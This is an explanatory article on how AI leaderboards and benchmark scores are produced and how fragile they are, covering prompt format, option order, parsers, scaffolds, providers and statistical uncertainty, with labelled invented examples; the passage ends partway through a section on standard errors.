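# Reproducible AI model comparisons: leaderboards, model selection and safety assessment

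## What a leaderboard reports and what people decide with it

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by how well they do on a test. The test may be a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, or a running poll in which people compare models' answers and vote. Machine-learning researchers used shared benchmarks and public rankings long before chatbots, such as ImageNet for image recognition and GLUE for language understanding. They later did the same for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Zhao, Bangash and colleagues (2024) counted 1,045 leaderboards covering models with at least a billion parameters in *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)*. People who use leaderboards include software engineers looking for a model to build on and the companies and researchers who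 produce the models.

A firm that wants a model to summarize sales reports can choose from hundreds, and companies often use ranking platforms to narrow the choice, according to MIT News (2026) in *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable*. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluation results also inform decisions about deployment and regulation. Whether a ranking is reliable enough for these decisions depends on how it was produced, which involves more steps than the finished table shows.

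### From items to a rank

A leaderboard entry starts with items, which are the individual questions or tasks in a benchmark. MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice questions, has 14,042 items in 57 subjects. An evaluator needs a harness, which is software that presents each item to the model, collects the answer and scores it. One popular harness is lm-eval, from the research group EleutherAI.

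A harness leaves many settings for the evaluator to choose, including the wording of the prompt, the scoring method, the tools the model may use, the maximum length of its answers, the exact version of the model and the company whose servers run it. A full set of these choices is called a configuration. The same model can give different answers to the same items under different configurations, so a score always applies to a model and a configuration together.

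Grading is hard because a model can express a correct answer in many different words, and the best automatic tools for recognizing that two sentences mean the same thing are themselves language models, the kind of system being tested. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) call this the Key Problem in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. Evaluators get around it by restricting the answers so that a program can check them, which is why so many tests are multiple-choice, by using a second model as an LLM judge, or by paying people to read the answers. Human experts are slow and expensive, and LLM judges have known flaws. Even with a mechanical check, someone must decide which forms of an answer to accept. If the right answer is B and the model replies "The answer is (B)", a harness that searches the reply for a letter in brackets marks it right, while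 a harness that accepts only a reply beginning with B marks it wrong.

The harness should save item-level results, which record how each model did on each item in each run. Every later step is arithmetic on that record, though the arithmetic also involves choices. The table below gives results for three invented models on an invented benchmark of 900 history questions and 100 chemistry questions.

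| Invented model | History, correct of 900 | Chemistry, correct of 100 | Score over all 1,000 items | Mean of the two subject scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 810 (90.0%) | 30 (30.0%) | 84.0 | 60.0 |
| Birch | 779 (86.6%) | 60 (60.0%) | 83.9 | 73.3 |
| Cedar | 670 (74.4%) | 30 (30.0%) | 70.0 | 52.2 |

The fourth column, the micro average, counts every item equally. The last column, the macro average, counts every subject equally, so one chemistry item weighs as much as nine history items. Ash comes first by the micro average and Birch by the macro average, although both are calculated from the same graded answers. The choice of average also matters outside this invented example. Biderman and colleagues write that the micro average is the correct method for MMLU and that using the macro average shifts results by several percentage points. Yet reports of MMLU scores often don't state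 which average the evaluator used.

An aggregation rule is any formula that combines results on several items or benchmarks into a single score or ranking. Many leaderboards apply a further rule to combine whole benchmarks. Version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, for instance, combined six independently maintained benchmarks. The leaderboard then sorts the models by combined score, and the model with the best score gets rank 1.

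Most published tables include only the model's name, the benchmark's name and the score. Reuel and colleagues argue that this hides structure the reader needs. Their example is the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. The figure is actually accuracy on the advanced-math portion of MATH-500, one benchmark in the MATH family, as published by the company Artificial Analysis. Someone who compares it with another model's "MATH score" may be comparing results on different questions.

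### Leaderboards built from votes

The leaderboards discussed so far use test items with right answers. In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) call these static benchmark leaderboards and contrast them with arena-based ones, which use human preferences as evidence. The prototype for arena-based leaderboards is Chatbot Arena, which had collected over 240,000 votes when Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) described it in *Chatbot Arena*.

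A visitor to the site writes a prompt and gets two answers side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for either model, declaring a tie or rejecting both answers. The site shows the models' names only after the visitor votes, so their reputations cannot affect the vote. The site picks the pair, and it changes how often it draws each model as models are added and removed, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026).

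A leaderboard based on votes follows the same steps from item to rank. Each item is a prompt that a visitor wrote, normally only two models answer it, and the grade is a vote. Votes don't give a percentage correct to average, so the operator fits a statistical model to the wins and losses to estimate each AI model's strength. That strength has meaning only relative to the other models on the list, whereas a score of 84% correct is meaningful even if no other model took the test.

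Arena and static leaderboards also measure different things. A vote in an arena records which answer a person liked, and people can like a fluent answer that is wrong. But visitors ask about whatever they want, which no fixed set of exam questions can match. Chiang and colleagues found that the visitors' questions were diverse enough to separate models and that the votes agreed well with expert raters, though they were assessing their own platform. All eight computer scientists whom Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed preferred arena rankings to static ones. However, MIT News reported that in one case, removing two votes out of more than 57,000 changed which model came first.

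### What a rank leaves out

The micro averages in the table are 84.0, 83.9 and 70.0, so the ranks are 1, 2 and 3. If Birch had scored 77 instead of 83.9, the ranks would be the same.

For anyone making a choice, these are very different situations. With the original scores, taking the second-placed model instead of the first costs one correct answer in a thousand. If Birch is half the price of Ash, most buyers should take Birch. With the altered scores the same step down costs 70 correct answers in a thousand, and whether the saving is worth it depends on what a wrong answer costs. A table of ranks alone cannot tell a buyer which situation applies. (Prices are often missing as well. Seven of the eight researchers in the study by Sadeghi and colleagues wanted leaderboards to show cost, more than asked for any other missing feature.)

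A gap of one item could also be due to luck. A benchmark's items are a sample of the questions its designers could have asked, and another sample would have given another score. This uncertainty is usually expressed as a confidence interval, a range computed so that, over repeated sampling, it contains the true value at a stated rate, usually 95%. If the 1,000 items are a random sample from a large supply of similar ones, the standard formula gives Ash a 95% interval of about 81.7 to 86.3 and Birch one of about 81.6 to 86.2. These intervals overlap almost entirely, so Ash's higher rank is only weak evidence that it is better than Birch. Cedar's score of 70.0 has an interval of roughly 67 to 73, which is far below both, so luck in the choice of items is unlikely to explain its lower score.

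### Three decisions, and the evidence each one needs

Someone choosing a model needs one that suits their tasks, budget and tolerance for delay, and a general ranking addresses that need only indirectly. People making this choice seem to know this. The eight researchers whom Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed distrusted rankings but still used them as rough aids, and seven of them relied mainly on recommendations from peers. The sample was small, mostly doctoral students, and recruited through one Canadian university's computer science department and personal contacts, but the findings fit with earlier work. *More than Marketing?* (2024), an interview study of 19 practitioners, found that people in product and policy roles often considered public benchmarks insufficient for a final choice, and built internal tests or turned to other kinds of evaluation. A buyer can reasonably use a leaderboard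 to make a shortlist, but needs prices and results on tasks like their own to make the final decision.

A researcher or a journalist may instead want to establish that one model is better than another. This factual claim can be true even if nobody should buy the better model. Supporting it requires the same items and grading for both models, a defensible configuration for each, and an estimate of how much of the difference could be due to chance. The claim must also specify what the model is better at. For example, a test of graduate-level science questions supports a claim about answering such questions. If both models get nearly everything right, the benchmark is saturated (it no longer separates strong models), so a tie is weak evidence that the two are equally good.

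The third decision, whether a model is safe enough to release, is the one for which ranks are least suited. Suppose a developer has decided not to release any model that can complete more than 20% of a set of cyberattack tasks, and suppose that Ash completes 35%, Birch 41% and Cedar 60%. Ash has rank 1 for safety and is still well over the limit. If the figures were 2%, 5% and 9%, Cedar would be last and under the limit. The decision turns on the distance from a threshold, and position relative to other models has no bearing on it. (Even the positions are less settled than they look, since different safety benchmarks can put the same models in different orders.)

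Safety decisions also call for a different way of running the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, gives guidance on this in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends that graders always apply the same criteria to every model's output, but that evaluators decide how strictly to standardize prompts based on the test's purpose. To see whether a prompt suits one model better than another, an evaluator holds the prompt constant. To find out what a model is capable of, the evaluator may have to adjust the prompt over several runs until the model stops refusing or misunderstanding the task, because a prompt that works badly reveals little about what the model can do. A fair comparison can therefore underestimate a model's capabilities too much to support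 a release decision. If it underestimates every model equally, their ranking stays the same, but a dangerous model could score below the threshold for being considered dangerous.

In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluations were only beginning to emerge. It added that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective.

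### Reproducible, replicable, robust

All three decisions need numbers that hold up when somebody checks them, and there are several ways to check. *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (US National Academies, 2019) found that what one discipline means by "reproducible" another means by "replicable". The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in computer science, adopted the two terms with their meanings swapped relative to common usage elsewhere. The definitions below follow the National Academies for the first two terms and The Turing Way, a community handbook on research practice, for the third.

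A result is reproducible if the same data and the same code give the same number. For a leaderboard, this means that a second person can run the published scoring code on the item-level results and get 84.0 for Ash. On a voting platform, they would recompute the ranking from the votes. Reproducing a result shows that the arithmetic is as described, but not that the number is right. If the harness wrongly rejected every reply of the form "The answer is (B)", each rerun will give the same wrong score.

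A result is replicable if a fresh run, with newly collected data, gives a similar result. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so asking Ash and Birch the same 1,000 questions again might give scores of 83.6 and 84.1. Both scores would have replicated to within half a point, but the claim that Ash beats Birch would not have. A more demanding replication would use new questions on the same subjects.

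Public reporting is weakest on the original settings, which anyone attempting a fresh run needs to know. Reuel and colleagues examined about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric and found at least one basic setting missing from 96.5% of them, such as the limit on answer length or the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. They call this a gap in reproducibility, by which they mean whether an outsider can run the evaluation again. In the National Academies' terms, much of the missing information would be needed for replication.

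A result is robust if other defensible choices lead to a similar result. The Turing Way uses the term for different analyses of the same data, such as the two averages in the table. Ash's lead over Birch is not robust, because it disappears under the macro average. For benchmarks, the definition has to be slightly broader, because the prompt and the order of the answer options are also defensible choices, and changing them means collecting new answers.

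To say how far two rankings agree, researchers commonly use Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair of models, count the pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtract the pairs that they put in opposite orders, and divide by the total number of pairs:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / (n(n − 1)/2)

where n is the number of models and there are no ties. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and 0 means no association. With Ash, Birch and Cedar there are three pairs. The micro and macro averages agree on two of them and disagree on Ash against Birch, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Tau uses only the order, so it has the same blind spot as the ranks: between the scores 84.0, 83.9, 70.0 and the scores 84, 77, 70 it is exactly 1. Some papers also rescale it. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, define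 their measure as (τ + 1)/2, which runs from 0 to 1, and a value of 0.5 on that scale is a tau of 0. Their experiments on MMLU show how much room there is for disagreement in practice: small changes to the format of the questions, such as different symbols in place of A, B, C and D, moved models by as many as eight places in a field of eleven.

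## Fixing the conditions under which the models are run

Comparing two models' scores requires fixing the configuration for both, down to the order of the answer options. How much each choice matters depends on the test. On multiple-choice questions with short answers, the method of extracting the answer can matter more than the wording of the prompt. When a model works as an agent, the scaffold (the software that gives it tools and runs it) has a large effect. Many companies host open models, and a bad provider can halve a model's score.

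### Prompt wording and option order

Evaluators often put a few solved examples, usually separated by line breaks, before the question to show the model what kind of answer they want. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 characters as the separator, with everything else unchanged. On MMLU, the gap between the best and worst separator was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. Any of the three models could be ranked first by choosing the right character. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?".

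These are gaps between extremes, and few evaluators would separate examples with a question mark. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% across all separators, so its worst result was far from typical. Su and colleagues also found that line breaks and exclamation marks generally worked well, and that naming the separator in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 14.2 points. Their results are better evidence that an odd separator can sharply lower a score than that sensible separators give different scores.

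In earlier experiments on eleven open models of the Llama 2 generation, Alzahrani and colleagues found that removing the subject's name from the instructions, or ending the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", barely changed the ranking (tau stayed above 0.8). The position of the right answer mattered much more. Llama2-7b scored 66.4% on MMLU when the right answer was always option A and 23.4% when it was always option D, while Llama2-70b-chat did best when it was always option C. Because models are biased towards different positions, any single order of the options helps some models and hurts others. An evaluator can reduce this problem by asking each question with the options in several orders and averaging the scores.

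Newer models that write out their reasoning before answering may be less sensitive to the prompt and temperature. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs benchmarks independently, compared how four popular codebases run GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. All four used different prompts, and their default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch tried various prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference of about 12 questions. Epoch found that the differences were not statistically significant and that repeated runs of one setup varied about as much.

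### Turning a reply into a grade

There are two main ways to get a language model's answer to a multiple-choice question. One is to let the model write a response and have a program look for the answer in the text. The other, called likelihood scoring, works because a language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. The evaluator calculates how probable each option is as a continuation of the prompt and counts the most probable one as the model's answer, so the model doesn't write anything.

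Alzahrani and colleagues compared three forms of likelihood scoring. In symbol scoring, the prompt shows all the options and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. In cloze scoring, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the options' full texts, adjusted for length. In hybrid scoring, the prompt shows all the options, but the evaluator compares the probabilities of their full texts. Symbol scoring gave the highest scores and also the strongest bias towards particular letters. Cloze scoring removed that bias, but models tended to score poorly. Alzahrani and colleagues recommended hybrid scoring but acknowledged that it didn't make rankings fully stable.

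If the model writes its answer, the grade depends on the parser, the part of the harness that finds the answer in the text. The Open LLM Leaderboard, run by the model-sharing company Hugging Face, had a serious parser problem with MATH-Hard, a benchmark of 1,324 difficult mathematics problems. Models had to finish with the words "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." Many models gave the right answer in another form and got no credit. The parser also failed on some sets and matrices, and treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different numbers.

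*Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that Hugging Face replaced the parser that read models' answers and re-scored all 3,751 models ever submitted. On average, models got credit for 61 more problems, which raised their scores by 4.66 points. The scores of Qwen models more than doubled. Those of DeepSeek models almost tripled, mainly because these models usually put the final answer in a box, a notation the old parser couldn't read. The top 20 on MATH-Hard changed almost completely. On the overall leaderboard, which averaged in other benchmarks, the top four kept their places, but some models rose by 200 places or more.

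Adding 4.66 points to every model's score would not have changed the ranking. It changed because the old parser penalized some model families far more than others. Whether the old scores were wrong depends on their intended use. A company whose software needs answers in an exact format might want to know which models ignore that format, but the leaderboard presented the scores as a measure of mathematical ability.

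Evaluators who keep the models' replies can fix a parser and recompute the scores without running any model again. Hugging Face had done this after an earlier parser fault, but a forum thread by MaziyarPanahi, *Llama-3.1 70B Math Hard doesn't match its dataset*, described a side effect. One model's score on the leaderboard was much higher than its score in the published item-level results. A maintainer said that the team had recomputed the scores from the same replies and had perhaps not updated the detailed files.

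### The fragility grid

In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) varied option order, prompt format and scoring method together. Parupudi tested 12 open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, all tuned to follow instructions. Each model answered the same 3,679 four-option questions from MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA under 26 configurations. In 24 of them, which combine four prompt formats with six option orders, the model writes its answer. The other two use cloze scoring. Parupudi calls the resulting set of about 1.15 million graded answers a fragility grid. The temperature was 0 throughout, so the models always took the most probable next word.

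The reference configuration has lettered options in their original order and written answers. gemma4-31b ranked first under this configuration with 88.0%, but its score ranged from 30.6% to 88.6% across the grid. Even mixtral-8x7b, the model whose score varied least, had a range of 18.5 points. The mean Kendall's tau between the reference ranking and the others was 0.42, so changing the configuration reversed the order of about 29% of the 66 model pairs on average. The lowest tau was −0.09, which means essentially no agreement.

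Four models came first under at least one configuration:

| Prompt and scoring | Configurations | First place | Winner's score | Lead over second, in items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters with full stops, written answer | 6 | gemma4-31b in all | 87.3–88.6% | 158–206 |
| Letters in brackets, written answer | 6 | gemma4-31b in all | 81.5–82.5% | 187–240 |
| Numbers 1–4, written answer | 6 | qwen3-14b in all | 60.1–62.8% | 91–292 |
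| Letters with a longer instruction, written answer | 6 | gemma4-31b in 4, qwen3-14b in 2 | 74.2–75.4% | 7–27 |
| Cloze scoring | 2 | llama3.3-70b in 1, mixtral-8x7b in 1 | 61.0% and 60.5% | 1 and 3 |

Parupudi varied option order, prompt format and scoring method one at a time and counted the items that each model got right every time. On average, models got 60% of items right across all the option orders tested, 40% across all the prompt formats and 31% across all the scoring methods. Scoring method had the largest effect for nine of the 12 models, although it had the fewest variants.

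The paper's main argument is about individual items. Parupudi calls an item robust for a model if the model gets it right under all 26 configurations or wrong under all 26, and fragile otherwise. The reference ranking has 11 pairs of neighbouring models. When only the items that are robust for both models are counted, five pairs have identical results, four differ on one item, and two have differences that cancel out. On average, fragile items account for 95.7% of the gap between neighbours. Parupudi concludes that the order of neighbouring models is "not in the data".

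Some attempts to make benchmarks cheaper to run keep only the items that best separate strong models from weak ones. In the grid, the 100 items that did this best were fragile for 96% of models on average, against 85% for all items. A shortened benchmark may therefore depend more on the configuration than the full one does.

### How much of the fragility is real

Cloze scoring is a poor test of chat-tuned models because people use these models by reading what they write, and cloze scoring doesn't have them write anything. It also hides the options from the model, which changes the task as well as the grading. Parupudi defends cloze scoring as a default in common evaluation software. Likelihood scoring in general is a default, but the usual version for MMLU in lm-eval, as Alzahrani and colleagues describe it, shows the model the options and compares the likelihoods of their letters. Cloze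 scoring was the standard for ARC.

Without the two cloze configurations, only two of the four champions remain. Llama3.3-70b and mixtral-8x7b each won only once, both under cloze scoring, by one item and three items respectively. Mixtral-8x7b came eleventh with 62.9% under the reference configuration, but first with 60.5% under cloze scoring because the other models' scores fell more. Gemma4-31b's 31% almost certainly also comes from cloze scoring, because the model got at least 41% with every style of written answer when the options were in their original order. Parupudi acknowledges that the number four is not robust and falls to three if TruthfulQA is left out.

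A deeper problem with the argument about robust items is that the definition produces much of the result. An item counts as robustly correct only if the model gets it right under all 26 configurations, so adding a configuration can lower the share of robust items but never raise it. If a model had a 95% chance of answering each item correctly under each configuration, independently, only about 26% of the items (0.95²⁶) would be robustly correct. Real errors are not independent, so this isn't an estimate for the models in the grid, but it shows how strict the standard is.

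Items that a model always gets wrong count as robust, so Parupudi argues that fragile items are not simply hard ones. But a model that doesn't know an answer will rarely be wrong in all six option orders. Each of the four options comes first at least once, so a model that always chose the first option would be right at least once and wrong at least once on every item, and all its answers would count as fragile. If one model knows an answer and its neighbour guesses, the item is evidence that the first model is better, but the definition of robust excludes it. Between 72 and 336 items per pair remain, at most 9% of the benchmark, and it is unsurprising that neighbouring models tie on them.

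The changes in ranking don't depend on this definition. Even if both cloze configurations had the lowest tau in the grid, the average for the others would be below 0.5. (Some of the reversals are between models with nearly equal scores, such as the three that scored about 80% and were within 0.1 points of each other.) Replacing letters with numbers also changed the winner under all six option orders, by at least 91 items.

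That result may partly reflect how the harness read the answers. When numbers replaced letters, with the options in their original order, gemma4-31b fell from 88.0% to at most 60.2%. It is hard to believe that the model knew so much less. Each reply could contain only eight tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and the harness marked a reply as wrong if it couldn't find an answer. The letter parser converted replies to capitals and looked for a free-standing A, B, C or D, so it would read "This is a" as a choice of A. The paper's detailed list of prompts and settings also mentions no chat template, the standard formatting around messages that chat-tuned models are trained on. The published data include counts of unreadable replies, but the paper doesn't separate them from wrong answers and leaves that to future work. Until someone separates them, the grid is strong evidence that these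 harness choices change rankings, but weaker evidence that the models' knowledge is so unstable.

### Temperature and length limits

Using the same temperature for every model can be difficult. Epoch AI's benchmarking hub runs each model at its default temperature, which may differ between models. An evaluator who instead chooses one temperature for all models may find that a provider does not accept it. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, found a provider that rejected a temperature of 0 and accepted only 0.6.

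Length limits matter most for models that reason at length. According to Epoch AI, the open model gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens to answer GPQA Diamond questions properly, and some providers cut it off earlier. A reply that stops before the answer usually counts as wrong, so a limit that doesn't affect a concise model can lower the score of a more verbose one. The provider may also apply a different limit from the one the evaluator requests. Zhu and Zhang recorded a case in which a provider ignored the limit and the output was 39 times the permitted length.

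### Scaffolds

SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix problems in real software projects. A model needs a scaffold to open files, edit code and run programs. This software has its own prompt and settings, and determines which tools the model has and how it uses them. Scores from different scaffolds therefore reflect the software as well as the models. Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds changed the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. These maximums exceed the six-point range for gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, though the models and tasks differ.

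The computer an agent works on can also affect its score. Anthropic ran one of its Claude models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with six different allowances of computing resources. The model, harness and tasks stayed the same, but success rates rose with the allowance, mainly because fewer runs crashed.

### Providers and model versions

Anyone may host an open-weight model, and dozens of companies sell access to the popular ones. To test whether the choice of provider affects scores, Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, four times each. Scores for Zhipu's GLM-4.6 across 15 providers ranged from around 80% (Together, and Fireworks when accessed directly) to below 40% (Mancer and AtlasCloud), as The Decoder reported from Epoch's chart.

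Much of this gap is due to missing answers. Some providers refused requests because of rate limits, returned empty replies or cut replies off early. Epoch retried up to three times and then marked the item wrong, which it normally doesn't do when it publishes scores. Marking failures as wrong makes sense for measuring what a customer would get, but it is a poor measure of how well GLM-4.6 knows science. Some faults produce no error message. For example, Amazon's service, accessed through an intermediary, didn't receive the setting that controls how much gpt-oss reasons, so the low, medium and high settings all performed the same.

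Epoch also found that providers served GLM-4.6, then a new model, noticeably less well than the established Qwen3. Services are therefore least reliable just after a release, when readers most want scores. Evaluators can guard against this by first running a benchmark with a known score through the provider, and by counting failed requests separately from wrong answers.

A hosted model can also give different answers to identical requests. Zhu and Zhang sent a model 100 requests to rank ten candidate solutions to an arithmetic problem, and sent the same requests again a day later. They had decided in advance that at least 99 of the rankings should match. Only 78 did, although the model's name and everything else the provider reported about it were unchanged.

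Outputs varied almost as much between runs on the same day as between runs on different days, although Zhu and Zhang first described the variation as the model drifting overnight. When they repeated the requests five times a day on two days, typical agreement was 80.5% between runs on the same day and 80.0% between runs on different days. A second round over five days gave 81.5% and 81.0%. Same-day agreement ranged from 74% to 88% across services from four providers. A likely cause is that servers process many customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch slightly changes the calculations. When two continuations are almost equally probable, that can change the output even at temperature 0. Zhu and Zhang tested this on their own server with software designed to prevent the effect. Agreement was 98.7% on a quiet server but fell to 89.3% under load. They don't claim to have proved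 that batching causes the differences on commercial services.

In these figures, a single swap anywhere among ten solutions counts as a mismatch, and many of the solutions were almost equally good. In the original test, the top choice stayed the same in 95 of the 100 cases, and 98.6% of the pairwise orderings matched. The figures don't measure errors in benchmark scores, where answers that change from right to wrong tend to offset others that change from wrong to right. But someone who reruns a benchmark on a hosted model shouldn't expect the same result on every item.

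Over longer periods, the provider may replace the model itself. Names that include a date, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, consistently led to the same version in Zhu and Zhang's checks. The provider can redirect names without a date to a different version, or retire them. Evaluators should therefore use dated names where they exist and save the model name returned with each reply. Even a dated name doesn't guarantee identical behaviour, since the provider can change the hardware and software that run the model.

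### One configuration, the best one or a sample

An evaluator can handle these choices by using one configuration for every model, searching for the best configuration for each model, or testing every model under a sample of configurations. The invented scores below show that each approach can produce a different winner. The micro averages in the previous section come from configuration 1.

| Invented model | Config. 1 | Config. 2 | Config. 3 | Config. 4 | Best | Mean |
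|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 84.0 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 76.0 | 84.0 | 76.0 |
| Birch | 83.9 | 81.0 | 82.0 | 79.1 | 83.9 | 81.5 |
| Cedar | 70.0 | 88.0 | 64.0 | 66.0 | 88.0 | 72.0 |

Using configuration 1 for all three models shows which does best in that setup, in this case Ash. This is the usual design of a public leaderboard. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Capabilities* (2025), for example, uses a set prompt format for each benchmark and publishes the raw prompts. The design is cheap to run and easy to check, and it suits a buyer who will use the model in a similar way. But a shared configuration isn't necessarily neutral. In the fragility grid, an evaluator who used lettered options for every model would have ranked gemma4-31b first, while one who used numbered options for every model would have ranked qwen3-14b first.

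Taking each model's best score measures what it can do when someone sets it up well, and Cedar wins on this measure. It suits developers who plan to tune the setup anyway, and safety assessments, where a bad prompt could hide a dangerous ability. Epoch AI makes a similar distinction for agents, saying that a standard scaffold is usually enough for comparing models, but that measuring the limits of what they can do requires leading products such as Claude Code. However, trying more setups raises a model's best score, partly through luck. If a company tries 50 setups for its own model and one for a rival's, the comparison measures how much effort went into setting up each model. In a fair comparison, evaluators try the same number of setups for every model, choose each model's best setup on one set of items and report its score on another.

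Averaging over a sample of configurations shows which model can be expected to do best when the setup is unknown. Birch has the highest average, and its scores vary by less than five points. This method suits an organization whose staff will all write their own prompts. It is also the best of the three for testing whether a claim that one model beats another is robust. The evaluator can report the average difference between the two models, the range of differences and the share of configurations in which each one leads. Ash leads Birch in only one of the four configurations, by a tenth of a point.

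The result depends on which configurations are sampled. Gemma4-31b led in 16 configurations of the fragility grid and qwen3-14b in eight, but three of the four formats for written answers used letters. With two lettered formats and two numbered ones, the count might have been close to even. The evaluator should therefore choose configurations that resemble the expected use and publish the list before seeing the scores. Cost also limits the sample. Parupudi could afford to run 26 configurations because each written answer was at most eight tokens long. For agents that work on a task for hours, an evaluator may be able to afford only two or three scaffolds.

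## Measuring the uncertainty of a score and of a difference

Even with the configuration fixed, a score depends partly on which items the benchmark contains and on randomness in the model's answers. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a survey of over 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics. Much of the current advice on measuring this uncertainty follows *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which applies standard formulas from other sciences to language models.

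The example in this section is an invented benchmark of 500 independent items. Model A gets 420 right (84%) and model B gets 410 right (82%).

### The standard error of one score

Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and suppose that a model would get a share p of all possible items right. An item drawn at random is then 1 − p above the average with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is

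p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Variances of independent items add up, so the number of right answers on n items has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n to get the score divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of the result:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The true p is unknown, so evaluators use the observed score instead. This gives a standard error of √(0.84 × 0.16/500), or 1.6 points, for A and 1.7 points for B. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent draws roughly follows a bell curve, so about 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. The 95% intervals are therefore 80.8 to 87.2 for A and 78.6 to 85.4 for B. Halving their width would take four times as many items.

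If items can earn partial credit, the evaluator should replace p(1 − p) with the variance of the actual scores. Miller points out that Meta's Llama 3 report used p(1 − p) even for such scores, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

### What the standard error leaves out

The standard error estimates how much the score would typically change if someone drew another 500 items from the same source and ran the model once in the same way. It doesn't cover changes in configuration. A score of 70% on MMLU has a 95% interval of less than one percentage point on either side, far smaller than the changes Su and colleagues produced by varying only the separators.

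The standard error doesn't account for faulty items either. If the answer key is wrong for 15 of the 500 items, another 500 items by the same writers would probably contain about as many mistakes, so a larger benchmark would shrink the standard error but not the share of faulty items. The formula also can't show whether the items resemble the work a buyer has in mind. A very precise estimate of a model's accuracy on tax-law questions can be a poor guide to how well it drafts letters to clients.

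When an LLM judge grades the answers, its errors add to the uncertainty. Arawjo found in simulations that running statistical tests directly on a judge's scores produces too many false findings. For many measures of agreement, the risk was highest when the judge agreed almost perfectly with human graders, which is when researchers feel safest relying on it. Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, in which people grade a small sample of the answers. The evaluator uses that sample to estimate the judge's bias, then corrects both the score and its interval.

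### Items that share a source

The formula assumes that items are independent, but in many benchmarks they are not. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong at once, so the questions carry less information than the same number of independent questions would.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which social scientists use for grouped data. The evaluator subtracts the average score from each question's score and adds up the differences within each passage. The evaluator then squares these totals, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of questions. If scores on the same passage tend to be above or below average together, the totals are large and so is the standard error. For Anthropic models on DROP, the clustered error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one 0.44,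 so the 9,622 questions gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, the clustered error was almost twice the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

When all groups have m items, a simple formula from survey statistics gives the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

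Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how similar results are within a group. The items are effectively independent when ρ = 0, and each group provides only as much information as a single item when ρ = 1.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how much grouping matters with GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that makes many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. Qiu scored a small mathematics model on repeated draws of 100 problems. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants each of ten templates. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals were the same width in both cases, so with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

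Correcting for this afterwards works poorly when there are few groups. A common method is the cluster bootstrap, which redraws whole groups at random many times to see how much the score varies. With ten templates, its intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. Qiu also drew 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects. When all 40 came from one project, the bootstrap intervals never contained the true score, because there were no other projects to redraw. Estimating ρ from earlier results and using it to widen the ordinary interval worked much better, with 93% to 98% of intervals containing the true score on the concentrated sets of GSM-Symbolic problems. But it is better to avoid the problem by drawing items from as many sources as possible. With 20 templates, going from five variants of each to ten lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%.

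Groups differ a lot in how much they matter. Typical values of ρ were 0.74 for templates and 0.03 for software projects.

### Why ten runs of 50 items are not 500 items

Suppose the evaluator has only 50 items, runs model A on each of them ten times and gets 420 right answers out of 500. Using n = 500 gives the same interval as before, 3.2 points either side of 84%. But if the model answers each item the same way every time, the last nine runs add no information, so the correct n is 50 and the interval is 10.2 points either side.

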